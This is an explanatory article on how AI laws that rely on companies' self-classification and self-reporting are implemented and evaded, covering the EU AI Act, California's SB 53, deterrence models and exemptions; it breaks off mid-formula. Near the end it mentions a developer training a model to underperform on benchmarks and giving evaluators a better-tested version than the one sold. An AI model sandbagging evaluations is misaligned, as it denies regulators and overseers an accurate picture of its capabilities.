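# How AI regulations that depend on the cooperation of regulated parties are implemented and circumvented

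## Where an AI rule depends on the parties it regulates

Laws on artificial intelligence place duties on the companies that build, sell or use AI systems. Whether these duties change anything depends heavily on the regulated party, meaning the company or other body on which the duty falls, because it knows how its system behaved in testing and the government mostly does not. Legislatures have therefore left much of the early work of enforcement to companies, which decide whether the law covers their products, test them, write safety plans and report their own accidents. Enforcement also depends on national and local authorities, because a law may require them to inspect but they still have to find the inspectors.

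Tax collection, factory safety and aircraft certification rest on much the same arrangement, and did so long before anyone wrote a law about AI.

### From statute to practice

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI according to risk. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) explains that the strictest requirements apply to systems in a "high-risk" category and to the general-purpose models that pose the widest risks. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the party that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. A firm that sells software for ranking university applicants could have these duties, because software that decides who gets into a university is on the high-risk list.

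The EU AI Act leaves many questions open. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't define what is appropriate for admissions software. The European Commission answers some of these questions in guidelines, and standards bodies answer others in technical standards.

The firm then decides whether its product is an "AI system" and, if so, whether it belongs in the high-risk category. This is self-classification, in which the regulated party itself decides whether a law applies to it and in which category. If the product is high-risk, the firm sets up a process for managing risks, tests the software and writes the technical documentation. For most high-risk uses, it also certifies its own conformity, with no outside examiner. Once the product is on sale, the firm must report serious incidents. The market surveillance authority, the national body that checks and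 enforces the Act in a member state, gets involved only at this stage. It can demand the documents, examine the product and impose a fine. The heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue.

Firms' duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Because the amendment changed the rule itself, an admissions-software firm that does nothing about these duties in 2026 does not violate them. Implementation has still begun as *The Policy Implementation Process* (Van Meter and Van Horn, 1975) defines it, since it starts once a legislature has passed the law and committed the funds. Authorities can fall behind on their own duties before those of companies apply.

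Other AI laws differ in detail, but they may require five things of a company. It supplies a classification when it decides that a law applies to it. It has its systems tested by its own staff or by an auditor it hires and pays. It lets outsiders examine the model, the data or the records. It files reports when something goes wrong. It also writes plans. For example, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish and follow a safety framework.

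The law depends on the authority only for staff who are willing to enforce it. Without them, honest and dishonest reports alike go unread.

A company first decides whether the law applies to it. If it concludes that the law does not, it will not test, report or plan under that law. It usually has no reason to announce this conclusion, so the authority may never learn that there was a decision to check.

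### Ways of falling short

The implementation gap is the difference between what a rule formally requires and what people do in practice. If a law requires a yearly test and a company tests only once, that is a gap. The gap does not measure whether the rule is any good, since a law could have no implementation gap and still achieve nothing. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a law review essay on American proposals by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, separates whether companies can comply from whether compliance would reduce the harm.

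Evasion means breaking a rule and hiding it, as when a company gets a bad test result and files a false one. Lawful avoidance means staying outside a rule in a way the legislature accepts, as when a company stops selling the regulated product. Avoision falls between the two. Yew and colleagues define it as conduct that complies with the letter of a law, runs against its intent, and benefits the regulated party more than ordinary compliance would. In their clearest example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to get plants with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition. An AI company might try something comparable by adding a person who signs off on the software's output, and then arguing that the system has no autonomy.

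The legal borders can shift, because a court may later reject the company's interpretation. Yew and colleagues mention American patent defendants who relied on an exemption for experiments to cover work that raised revenue, and lost. They also concede that they found little documented avoision of the AI Act, which was still new, so their catalogue is mostly a forecast based on other industries.

Paper compliance means producing the documents or creating the offices that a rule requires without changing the practice the rule is meant to change. A company that appoints a safety officer nobody consults has complied on paper. Scholars also call this symbolic or cosmetic compliance.

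All of these words describe conduct. They leave open why a company fell short, and the cause matters a great deal for the remedy.

Some companies do not want to comply. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. Firms facing these costs have a reason to look for ways around the Act.

Other regulated parties cannot comply. Around the end of 2023, Guha and colleagues noted that watermarking, which would put a hidden, detectable signal into AI output, had been proposed while experts disputed whether anyone could do it reliably for text. Authorities can also be unable to enforce a rule. In the same essay, Guha and colleagues found no American agency with the position or resources to audit AI systems.

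Some rules are also too vague to follow. A duty to make a system "fair" doesn't specify which formula an engineer should use to measure fairness. Computer scientists have proposed several, and have proved that certain combinations of them are impossible to satisfy except in special cases. Two companies could therefore both work hard to make their systems fair, yet each system could fail the test the other company used.

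Older research on public programmes uses similar categories. *The Policy Implementation Process* describes the disposition of those who carry out a policy by how well they understand it, whether they accept or reject it, and how strongly they feel. Garry Brewer and Peter deLeon's 1983 list of six factors, reproduced in a textbook chapter titled *Factors Influencing Policy Implementation*, includes the clarity of the policy, the incentives of those who carry it out and the resources they receive. A bigger fine may persuade an unwilling company to comply, but it does little for one that lacks the technology, and it may lead a confused one merely to produce paperwork. An inspector may be unable to tell the three apart, since none has filed the report. An unwilling company can also claim that the rule was unclear, and sometimes that will be true.

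### Seventy agreements in Oakland

A gap can also open when nobody is especially unwilling. Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973, third edition 1984), the best-known book on the subject, makes this argument by following a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California.

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a federal agency, had about $23 million for public works in Oakland and announced that the money would create 3,000 jobs for the long-term unemployed, most of them from racial minorities. The scheme centred on an aircraft hangar that the Port of Oakland would build and lease to World Airways, an airline that would then hire and train local people. The airline objected to any clause that would let the agency reclaim its money if hiring fell short, and agreed only to a hiring plan. Early in 1969 it replaced that plan with one that promised fewer minority jobs. The training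 scheme needed approval from the airline, the agency, two federal departments and the state of California. After nearly two years of negotiation, one of the federal departments vetoed it. By the end of 1971 the project had produced perhaps 100 jobs.

The hiring plan is the part that most resembles AI regulation. A company wrote its own promise, the agency could not penalize the company for breaking it, and the company later replaced it with a weaker one.

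Pressman and Wildavsky attributed the failure to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character" rather than to bad faith. The programme required roughly 70 agreements by their count, and too many people had to say yes and then keep their word. O'Toole (2011), in *The EDA in Oakland*, notes that money was available, local actors seemed well disposed and there was little open conflict.

Suppose that each agreement has the same chance *p* of success, that the outcomes are independent, and that one failure makes the whole programme fail. The chance that all 70 succeed is then *p*⁷⁰. If *p* is 95%, this is about 0.03, and the chance that every agreement so far has succeeded falls below half at the fourteenth. If *p* is 99%, the chance that all 70 succeed is about 0.49, so the programme is still slightly more likely to fail than to succeed, even though cooperation on any single agreement would look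 excellent.

Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that people try again. If each of two independent tries at an agreement has a 95% chance of success, both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and all 70 steps succeed with probability 0.9975⁷⁰, or about 0.84.

| Chance of success per try | All 70 succeed, one try each | All 70 succeed, two independent tries each |
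|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0006 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.99 |

Bundling questions into fewer deals also makes full agreement more likely. If seven bodies each settle ten of the questions in a single deal, and each deal has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is about 70%. *Implementing Public Policy*, a textbook by Hill and Hupe, reports Bowen's broader point that officials and companies deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation more likely than a series of independent chances would suggest. Game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others choose, then fits better than simple probability.

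The reply is persuasive for Oakland's paperwork but weaker where a party has a reason to refuse, because the second try then depends on the first. If a party that has refused once agrees only half the time when asked again, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time, and the probability that every step succeeds falls to about 0.17. Retries also take time, which the formula ignores.

None of these totals is a reliable forecast. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of implementation. O'Toole adds that the theory was fitted to the story afterwards. The formula also counts a programme that delivers half its intended jobs as a total failure, and it leaves out the discretion of front-line officials, who reshape a policy as they cope with their caseloads.

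The model's most serious omission for regulation is concealment. In it, each party openly agrees or refuses, but a regulated company can agree and then not do the work. Hill and Hupe summarise the conditions for perfect implementation set by the British scholars Brian Hogwood and Lewis Gunn. These include a single agency that depends minimally on others, and perfect obedience. An AI law that relies on self-classification and self-reporting meets neither condition from the start.

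The multiplication is still useful for thinking about a shorter chain. If the five things a company supplies and the one an authority supplies each worked 80% of the time, independently, all six would work together in about 26% of cases. The 80% is invented, but the example shows that a chain with weaker links than Oakland's can lose most of what the legislature intended with far fewer than 70 links.

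### Why the gap is hard to measure

Even the Oakland figures are in dispute. The city's mayor, John Reading, responded to a favourable review of the book with a letter to the *New York Times* citing a port report of more than 5,000 new jobs from a terminal and an industrial park. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, looked into the claims but could not settle them, because the regular employment statistics covered five counties and could not be broken down to show one part of the area. Miernyk also put the spending at more than $26 million across 53 projects by the end of 1972, so some of the dispute may be about which projects to count.

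Compliance with AI laws is especially hard to measure. A compliance rate is the share of companies covered by a law that comply with it. The companies that comply are often easy to count, since they file documents or post them online. Counting all the companies the law covers requires a list of them, and where companies classify themselves, no such list exists unless somebody else compiles it.

When companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, the recorded compliance rate can be much higher than the true one. Suppose a law covers 200 companies, but 150 decide that it does not apply to them, and 45 of the other 50 file the required report. An authority that knows only about the 50 will record 90% compliance, although the true rate is 22.5%. The recorded rate will rise if any of the five companies that did not file also decide that the law does not apply to them. Researchers found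 a similar problem in New York City, where outsiders could not tell whether a missing audit violated the city's audit law for hiring software, a condition known as null compliance.

The numerator of a compliance rate can also be misleading, because a count of filings includes safety plans even if nobody follows them. Even an accurate rate may not show how much a law changed companies' behavior. Van Meter and Van Horn expected implementation to go best where a policy requires little change and people already agree on its goals, so a law that mostly codifies what companies were already doing should have a very high rate.

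## Why companies comply, comply on paper, or do not comply

A company that already does what a law requires needs no threat to comply. Compliance costs other companies money, and economists usually start by comparing this cost with what a company expects to lose if it breaks the rule.

### The expected penalty

The standard model comes from Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, who assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, describes the version that economists use for companies, in which a firm complies if compliance costs no more than the chance of inspection multiplied by the fine. With other losses added, the condition for compliance is:

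C ≤ p × F + R

Here C is the cost of complying, p the chance that the authority catches and sanctions the company, F the penalty, and R any other expected loss, such as lost contracts or a damaged reputation. The expected penalty is p × F. The model assumes that the company counts only money and doesn't mind risk, so a 10% chance of a $10 million fine weighs as much as a guaranteed $1 million fine.

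Companies in the same industry can respond differently to the same fine because their compliance costs differ. If those costs were spread evenly between zero and $10 million, an expected penalty of $2 million would bring a fifth of the companies into compliance, and doubling it would bring in another fifth.

California's SB 53 sets a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation for large developers of advanced AI, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

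Suppose such a developer saves $5 million by committing a single violation. (The gains and probabilities in these examples are invented.) Even if it is certain to pay the maximum fine, it ends up $4 million better off. The fine can deter this violation only if R makes up the missing $4 million, as a 20% chance of losing a contract worth $20 million in profit would do exactly. A court might also find several violations in the same conduct, and the maximum fine for five would equal the gain.

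The EU AI Act ties its largest fines to a company's turnover, or yearly sales. Companies can be fined up to 7% of worldwide turnover for practices the Act prohibits, according to the amended text reproduced in *Remedies and penalties*. For providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the ceiling at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table applies these ceilings to a company with a turnover of $10 billion that gains the same $5 million, and sets R at zero.

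| Rule | Largest fine | Chance of sanction needed to deter a $5 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $300 million | 1.7%, or 1 in 60 |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | $700 million | 0.7%, or 1 in 140 |

The European figures make deterrence look easier than it is. They assume the maximum fine, but the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of a violation and keep the fine proportionate. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, the chance of a sanction would have to be ten times as high to deter a violation, or about 17% for a general-purpose model. The gain from a violation can also be much larger. If skipping an evaluation let this company release a model early and earn an extra $400 million, a 3% fine would not deter it even if the fine were certain.

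In the model, a legislature can make up for a small chance of detection with a large fine. Fines cost society almost nothing, as Becker noted, while inspectors need salaries, so heavy fines and few inspectors seem cheaper. Heyes gives several reasons why this works only up to a point. Statutes often cap fines, and a severe penalty that hardly anyone receives can seem arbitrary. A company also can't pay more than it owns, and some American corporations have moved their most hazardous activities into subsidiaries with few assets. If the fine is the same for small and large violations, a company that has decided to break the rule also has no reason to keep its violation small.

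### More compliance than the fines explain

American environmental regulation seemed to contradict the model. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington observed that agencies rarely inspected most pollution sources and seldom fined the violators they found, yet people thought the sources complied most of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox. *A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle, 2004) traces the evidence for it to American studies of enforcement in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

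Harrington's own explanation was that a company caught in a violation faces more than the fine, because the agency also treats it more strictly afterwards. The agency sorts companies into two groups. It rarely inspects the good group and fines its members lightly. It moves a company caught in a violation to the bad group, which faces more inspections and higher fines, and the company can return only after an inspector finds it complying.

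Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested this scheme in a laboratory experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. In one version, complying costs 200 per period. A company in the bad group faces a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 300 if caught violating. The expected fine is therefore 150, so a company that considered only the current period would violate. However, a company that an inspector finds complying has a 90% chance of returning to the good group, where the expected fine for a violation is only 10 (a 20% chance of a fine of 50).

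If a company in the bad group discounts each later period's costs by 10% and always violates, its expected costs total 1,500. If it instead complies when in the bad group and violates when in the good one, they total about 877. The lower figure depends on a 90% chance of returning to the good group. If that chance were 10%, the same strategy would cost about 1,737, and the company would do better to keep violating.

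This kind of targeting produces some compliance from fines that would otherwise produce none, but it may not produce much. With these numbers, a company would spend about 69% of its time in the good group, where it would violate, and the other 31% in the bad group, where it would comply. Cason and Gangadharan chose the numbers to give participants clear incentives, and an agency could choose better ones. The 114 students who played companies followed the incentives loosely. In this version, they complied 63% of the time in the bad group, where the model implies 100%, and 11% of the time in the good group, where it implies zero.

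Other economists have questioned the explanation. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's result assumes identical companies whose compliance costs the agency knows, and may not hold otherwise. *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) treats leniency as a trade in which the agency overlooks some violations to get more compliance elsewhere.

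Targeting the worst offenders may also waste sanctions. In an application to the American Clean Water Act, Shimshack and Ward (2018) found that an extra sanction deterred ten times as many violations when the agency directed it at infrequent violators. Maintaining a threat against these companies takes few sanctions because the agency seldom has to carry it out, not because they are more afraid of punishment.

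There may be little paradox to explain, because an agency tends to record a company as compliant unless the agency has shown that it isn't. Heyes cites a 1979 federal estimate that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were.

Nyborg and Telle found a similar problem in Norway, where inspections and prosecutions were rare, yet lasting serious violations also seemed rare. Since 1997, inspectors had found violations in 79% of inspections and major ones in 12%. The authority considered prosecution after about 3% of inspections. It normally sent a warning letter first and reserved prosecution for companies that failed to respond. Minor violations were common and carried little risk of punishment, while serious ones rarely lasted once the authority had found them. Becker's model predicts roughly this pattern. Nyborg and Telle also point out that there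 is a paradox only if compliance costs more than the expected penalty, and reliable figures on companies' costs are hard to get. Their data cover only Norway, but they are right that the American evidence was thin.

A later Norwegian experiment changed the chance of inspection directly. The environmental authority had a list of about 2,000 importers of Asian goods that might contain hazardous substances. It randomly chose which companies would receive a letter announcing many more audits and which it would audit. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, found that the letter had no effect on violations but that an audit reduced them. The violation rate was 26% among companies audited the year before and 41% among the rest.

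Telle attributes the letter's lack of effect to the practice of warning first. If a first offence brings only a warning, F is close to zero, so raising p hardly changes their product. An audit may work because it makes later punishment more likely, or because inspectors teach the company what the rules require, which lowers C. Both mechanisms would produce the same drop in violations, but the first is a reason for an AI regulator to impose more sanctions, and the second is a reason to give more technical advice.

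Inspections and sanctions generally work. In *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, Gray and Shimshack (2011) concluded from a review of the evidence that they reduce both violations and emissions. *Environmental enforcement and compliance*, a review that also draws on evidence from tax and workplace safety, agrees but finds that deterrence cannot fully explain how companies behave. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) mention research on two other influences, social norms and corporate culture. Engineers who would be ashamed to skip a safety test may run it even if nobody will check.

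### Persuasion with a threat behind it

A regulator often can't tell in advance which companies would comply willingly and which need a threat. To deal with both, *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes starting with advice and persuasion. If the company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves on to warnings, then fines, and eventually drastic measures such as taking away a licence. Ayres and Braithwaite draw this as a pyramid because the regulator should use the mild measures at the bottom most often. *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Valerie Braithwaite, 2007) adds that the regulator should return to milder measures once the company cooperates.

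The threat of severe penalties is supposed to make persuasion work. John Braithwaite argued in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that regulators can take a softer approach when they have severe penalties available, provided they also have milder ones. The milder penalties matter because nobody would believe a regulator that threatened to close a company over a late form.

The AI Act gives the Commission something like an enforcement pyramid for general-purpose models, with milder steps available before fines. It can request documents, seek access to a model for an evaluation, and ask for specific measures, and it can fine a provider that fails to cooperate with any of these. When it sets a fine, it must take into account commitments the provider has made, so cooperation can lower the fine. SB 53 leaves much less room to escalate against a company with billions in revenue, because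 the Attorney General can seek civil penalties of at most $1 million per violation.

The approach fails if companies don't believe the regulator will use its most severe sanctions. A company that sees a 1% chance of paying a $300 million fine will treat the threat as a $3 million cost. More drastic sanctions can be even less believable. If hospitals and businesses rely on a model, an order to take it off the market would hurt them too, and the developer may guess that the authority will back down. John Braithwaite accepts that poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful corporations, and suggests that they enlist other organisations to add pressure. A small national authority facing one of the largest AI developers might have to do the same.

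Braithwaite also cites recent studies as evidence that responsive regulation is effective, but *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) finds that gradual escalation has been hard to carry out in many respects. The article attributes part of the pyramid's popularity to practitioners, who like it because it gives them a theoretical reason to use their professional judgment. Its popularity among inspectors is therefore weak evidence that the pyramid works.

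*Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) mentions extensive research on how inspectors negotiate once they are on site. But an AI authority may never inspect a company that has quietly decided the law doesn't cover it.

### The cheapest way to satisfy the authority

When a law requires documents, a company can comply, openly refuse, or comply only on paper. Paper compliance can cost less than real compliance and carry less risk than open refusal.

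Suppose that writing a safety plan costs $0.5 million, while writing and following one costs $5 million in total. An authority can easily notice a missing plan, so it sanctions half of the companies that file nothing. It detects companies that ignore their own plans far less often, so it sanctions only 5% of them. The table gives a company's expected cost in each case, again using invented numbers and assuming no other losses.

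| What the company does | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $20 million | Fine of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files nothing | $0.5 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| Writes a plan and ignores it | $0.55 million | $1.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Writes a plan and follows it | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |

With a $1 million fine, refusing is slightly cheaper than writing the plan. With a $20 million fine, writing a plan and ignoring it is by far the cheapest choice, so the authority would receive many more plans but safety practice would stay the same. Real compliance is cheapest only if the fine exceeds $90 million, or if the authority keeps the $20 million fine and catches more than 22.5% of the companies that ignore their plans. An authority with a legal cap on its fines can only catch more companies, which requires people who can tell whether a company follows its plan.

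Yew and colleagues expect the AI Act to push companies in a similar direction, because its heavy fines are a reason to follow the letter of the law even for a company that wants to avoid the costs.

Companies can also spend money to make violations harder to find. Heyes describes factories that could set up "sanitized areas", clean but useless parts of a plant that lower the odds of an inspector sampling the illegal outlet. In Heyes's model, more frequent inspections or heavier fines can make pollution worse, because companies gain more from hiding it. More thorough inspections make hiding less worthwhile. Heyes also reports a model by Kambhu in which a stricter standard raises the fine at stake, so a company that is already violating spends more on contesting the fine and less on cleaning up. These results are theoretical, but an AI developer could try something similar by giving evaluators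 a more carefully tested version of a model than the one it sells.

One sociological explanation for paper compliance does not depend on fines. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt offices and procedures because outsiders expect to see them, while the daily work goes on separately because following every procedure would often get in its way. On this account, an AI company might appoint a safety committee because respectable AI companies have one, without anyone planning to deceive the authority.

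Lauren Edelman studied how employers and courts responded to American civil rights law. The statutes banned discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply, and many responded by setting up equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures. Judges later came to accept these offices and procedures as evidence of compliance, sometimes without asking whether they worked. If courts treat AI safety plans the same way, a company could defend itself in court with a plan it does not follow.

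Doreen McBarnet studied what she called creative compliance, in which lawyers and accountants arrange a company's affairs to fit the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. It is close to avoision. A company that has found a loophole can show its arrangement to an inspector and defend it in court, whereas a company that ignores its own safety plan passes inspection only if the inspector checks nothing beyond the plan.

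The Norwegian experiment gives some idea of how much an authority misses if it relies on companies' own paperwork. The authority randomly assigned companies to an inspector's visit or a self-audit, with the same form for both. Telle reports that the visits found violations at 54% of companies and the self-audits at 30%. Because the assignment was random, the two groups probably broke the rules about equally often, which would mean the self-audits missed more than two-fifths of the violators. Some of these companies may have lied, but Telle notes that others may not have known the rules.

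Nobody appears to have measured in a comparable way why AI companies comply. Yew and colleagues reasonably predict what companies will do from the costs and fines they face, but they leave out norms, culture and confusion. An experiment like Norway's would also be hard to run on AI companies. Norway's environmental authority could select importers from a complete list in customs records, whereas an AI authority would first have to find out which companies the law covers.

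## Who decides that a law applies: definitions, thresholds and exemptions

Legislatures use definitions, numerical thresholds and exemptions to decide which companies a law covers. Under the AI Act, each company applies these criteria to itself through a series of questions.

### Five questions under the AI Act

The firm that sells software for ranking university applicants must first decide whether its product is an "AI system". The Act defines this as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Ranking software trained on past admissions data easily meets this definition. A program that adds up grades with a formula a person wrote probably doesn't, because the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, exclude software that only follows human-written rules.

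The firm then asks whether its product has a link to the EU. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). A firm in Toronto that sells to a university in Lyon therefore has to comply.

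Next come the exemptions. The Act leaves out systems that serve only military or national security purposes, systems built solely for scientific research, and much open-source software. It also spares many older products. Under the July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the high-risk duties begin only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the admissions firm launches in November 2027, it can sell the same product for years without these duties, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 has all of them. The firm also has a reason to put off a redesign, even one that would make the product safer. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, which may catch sales to public universities.)

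If no exemption applies, the firm must decide whether the system is high-risk. Some systems qualify because they are safety components of products, such as lifts, that an outside body must assess, and others because their intended purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment and policing. The provider defines the intended purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

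Finally, the company works out its role. The admissions firm is the provider, and the university that uses the system is a deployer, with lighter duties. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or starts using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose.

The Act requires a record of only one of the conclusions that let a company avoid the high-risk duties:

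| What the company concludes about its product | Record the Act requires of that conclusion |
|---|---|
| It is not an AI system | None |
| It has no link to the EU | None |
| An exemption for research, open source or older products applies | None |
| It is not on the high-risk list | None |
| It is on the list but poses no significant risk | Written assessment and an entry in an EU database |

### Declaring a listed system harmless

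The last row of the table refers to Article 6(3), which lets a provider declare that a listed system is not high-risk. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare material for a later assessment. A provider can never use this route for a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data to evaluate traits such as their abilities, reliability or behaviour.

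The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidance on these conditions. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released in May, interprets them narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can qualify because it makes no judgment about the applicants, but software that scores or ranks applicants performs more than a narrow procedural task. The admissions firm's product would probably not qualify anyway, since ranking applicants on their personal data looks like profiling.

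The provider makes the assessment itself. It must write the assessment down before the product goes on sale, register the product in the EU database and hand over the assessment if a national authority asks. The 2026 amendment kept these duties but removed two items from the registration form. The European Union said it removed them to lower compliance costs, while calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

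An authority can use the database to choose which assessments to check, but a provider registers only if it accepts that its product is on the list. A company with a doubtful case can avoid the paperwork and the authority's attention by deciding that its product isn't on the list, or isn't AI. The database may therefore fill up with fairly careful companies and miss the ones inspectors most want to find.

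### Staying outside the law

Yew and colleagues sort avoision of the AI Act into three tiers: staying outside its scope, qualifying for an exemption, and getting into a category with lighter duties. Their catalogue was mostly a forecast when they published it in 2025, and there has been little opportunity to check it since.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so no company has had to evade them. The Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine their providers only since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

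Yew and colleagues worry that adding a person to sign off on the software's output would leave the danger in place, because people tend to rely too heavily on advice from AI. The Act's human oversight requirements, which might reduce this tendency, would not apply to a system outside its scope. But the legal argument that such software has no autonomy looks weak, because the Act's definition of an AI system expressly includes software that produces recommendations, and somebody always has to act on a recommendation. The European Commission also rejects a similar argument about high-risk status in its draft, since adding a person doesn't change what a system is for.

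A company could also surround a model with conventional software, which Yew and colleagues call "reverse AI washing". In the admissions case, a model might label each essay and a hand-written formula might turn the labels into a ranking. The firm could then say that a simple formula ranks the applicants, even though the ranking depends on the model's labels. The Commission's draft makes this harder to defend by treating connected AI components with a joint purpose as one system, to stop companies from designing around the rules. A component is excluded only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't materially influence the decision.

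A company could also run its model outside the EU and send the results to staff who are also outside the EU, who would make the decisions that affect people in Europe. The Act covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, but the company could argue that Europeans received a human decision rather than an AI system's output. This argument would be strained if the staff approved nearly everything the model suggested, but an authority would need records from abroad to show that they did.

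Google made a related argument in an American court when people sued it under an Illinois law on biometric data such as face scans. It argued that the law didn't apply because the processing took place on remote servers. The judge refused to dismiss the case at that stage, emphasizing that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

Companies can also try to get a narrower definition written into the law. Yew and colleagues mention that Workday, which makes recruiting software, was proposing rules that would cover AI only when it is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. A product that gives a recruiter several AI-generated signals might then fall outside the rules, because no single signal controls the outcome. This is ordinary lobbying and falls outside their taxonomy, but it could achieve more than any technical trick,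 because the law places no obligations on a company that its definition excludes.

### Using the exemptions

The research exemption covers systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It doesn't clearly exclude commercial laboratories. Yew and colleagues compare it to the research exemption in international whaling rules, which Japan used to kill about 330 whales a year. An AI company could label product development as research, keep the results secret and avoid the Act's duties while it builds up patents and talent.

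Calling its work research may help the company less than the whaling comparison suggests. A separate provision already excludes most research and testing before a system reaches the market, so the company would have had few duties at that stage. Once it sells the product, research is no longer the sole purpose. Leakage from research into products seems a more serious problem. Yew and colleagues point out that the same team often does both kinds of work, and that research-only datasets sometimes end up in commercial products. If a company doesn't track where its data came from, this can happen without anyone deciding to break a rule.

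New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, takes effect in January 2027. According to an analysis on Mondaq, it exempts accredited universities that do academic research, but only if they don't later transfer the intellectual property to a company. This condition is meant to keep companies from benefiting from the academic exemption.

The AI Act's open-source exemption is broad for ordinary systems but doesn't apply to high-risk ones. The admissions firm could publish all its code and still have every duty of a high-risk provider. General-purpose models get a partial exemption if the developer publishes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk don't qualify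 for the partial exemption.

Yew and colleagues expect some "open-washing", in which a company claims to be open source but restricts the licence, withholds documentation or releases a model that hardly anyone else can afford to run. They also describe large companies giving models away to weaken competitors. This may harm competition, but the models are open, so a regulator would struggle to identify which condition of the exemption the company had abused. Because the exemption does not cover the riskiest systems and models, open-washing threatens the Act's aims for innovation and transparency more than its strictest safety rules.

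### Choosing a lighter category

A company that can't leave the Act's scope may still be able to move into a category with fewer duties. Yew and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to sell AI to schools. It may have to comply with the high-risk rules if it markets an education product, but it may reach the same pupils with fewer duties by offering a general-purpose model that schools happen to use. They suggest this may already be happening, since companies have marketed what they call general-purpose models to the education sector. This isn't proof of avoision, because the models may in fact be general-purpose.

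The European Commission has proposed treating high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose, and classifying the system as high-risk, if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service would not help if the provider's advertising promotes them.

This closes one route but gives a provider more reason to exclude admissions work clearly in all its materials, even if it knows that some universities will use the system for it anyway. A university that does so changes the system's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would normally have to help the university with documentation and technical access, and the 2026 amendment added fines for failing to do so. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody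 should turn its system into a high-risk one. The university would then have to document and test a system that it didn't build and may not be able to examine.

Yew and colleagues call this kind of strategy "finger-pointing" and found an example under European data protection law. Microsoft maintained that schools, not Microsoft, had to tell students how their data was used, because the schools controlled the data.

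Deployers can also exploit the law's definitions. A company that retrains a high-risk system may count as having modified it substantially, which would make the company the provider. If it instead steers the system with written instructions, the system's behaviour might change just as much, but the company could argue that it had not modified the system.

The Act classifies general-purpose models partly by how capable they appear on benchmarks, or standard tests, so a developer could also influence its model's classification by choosing tests on which the model does poorly or by training it to underperform. But AI companies usually want high scores to show customers, and a developer that tried this would have to explain why its advertising described a much more capable model than its regulatory file did.

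### The compute threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and meet extra requirements, including on cybersecurity and documentation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

Engineers commonly estimate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, with this formula:

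C ≈ 6 × N × D

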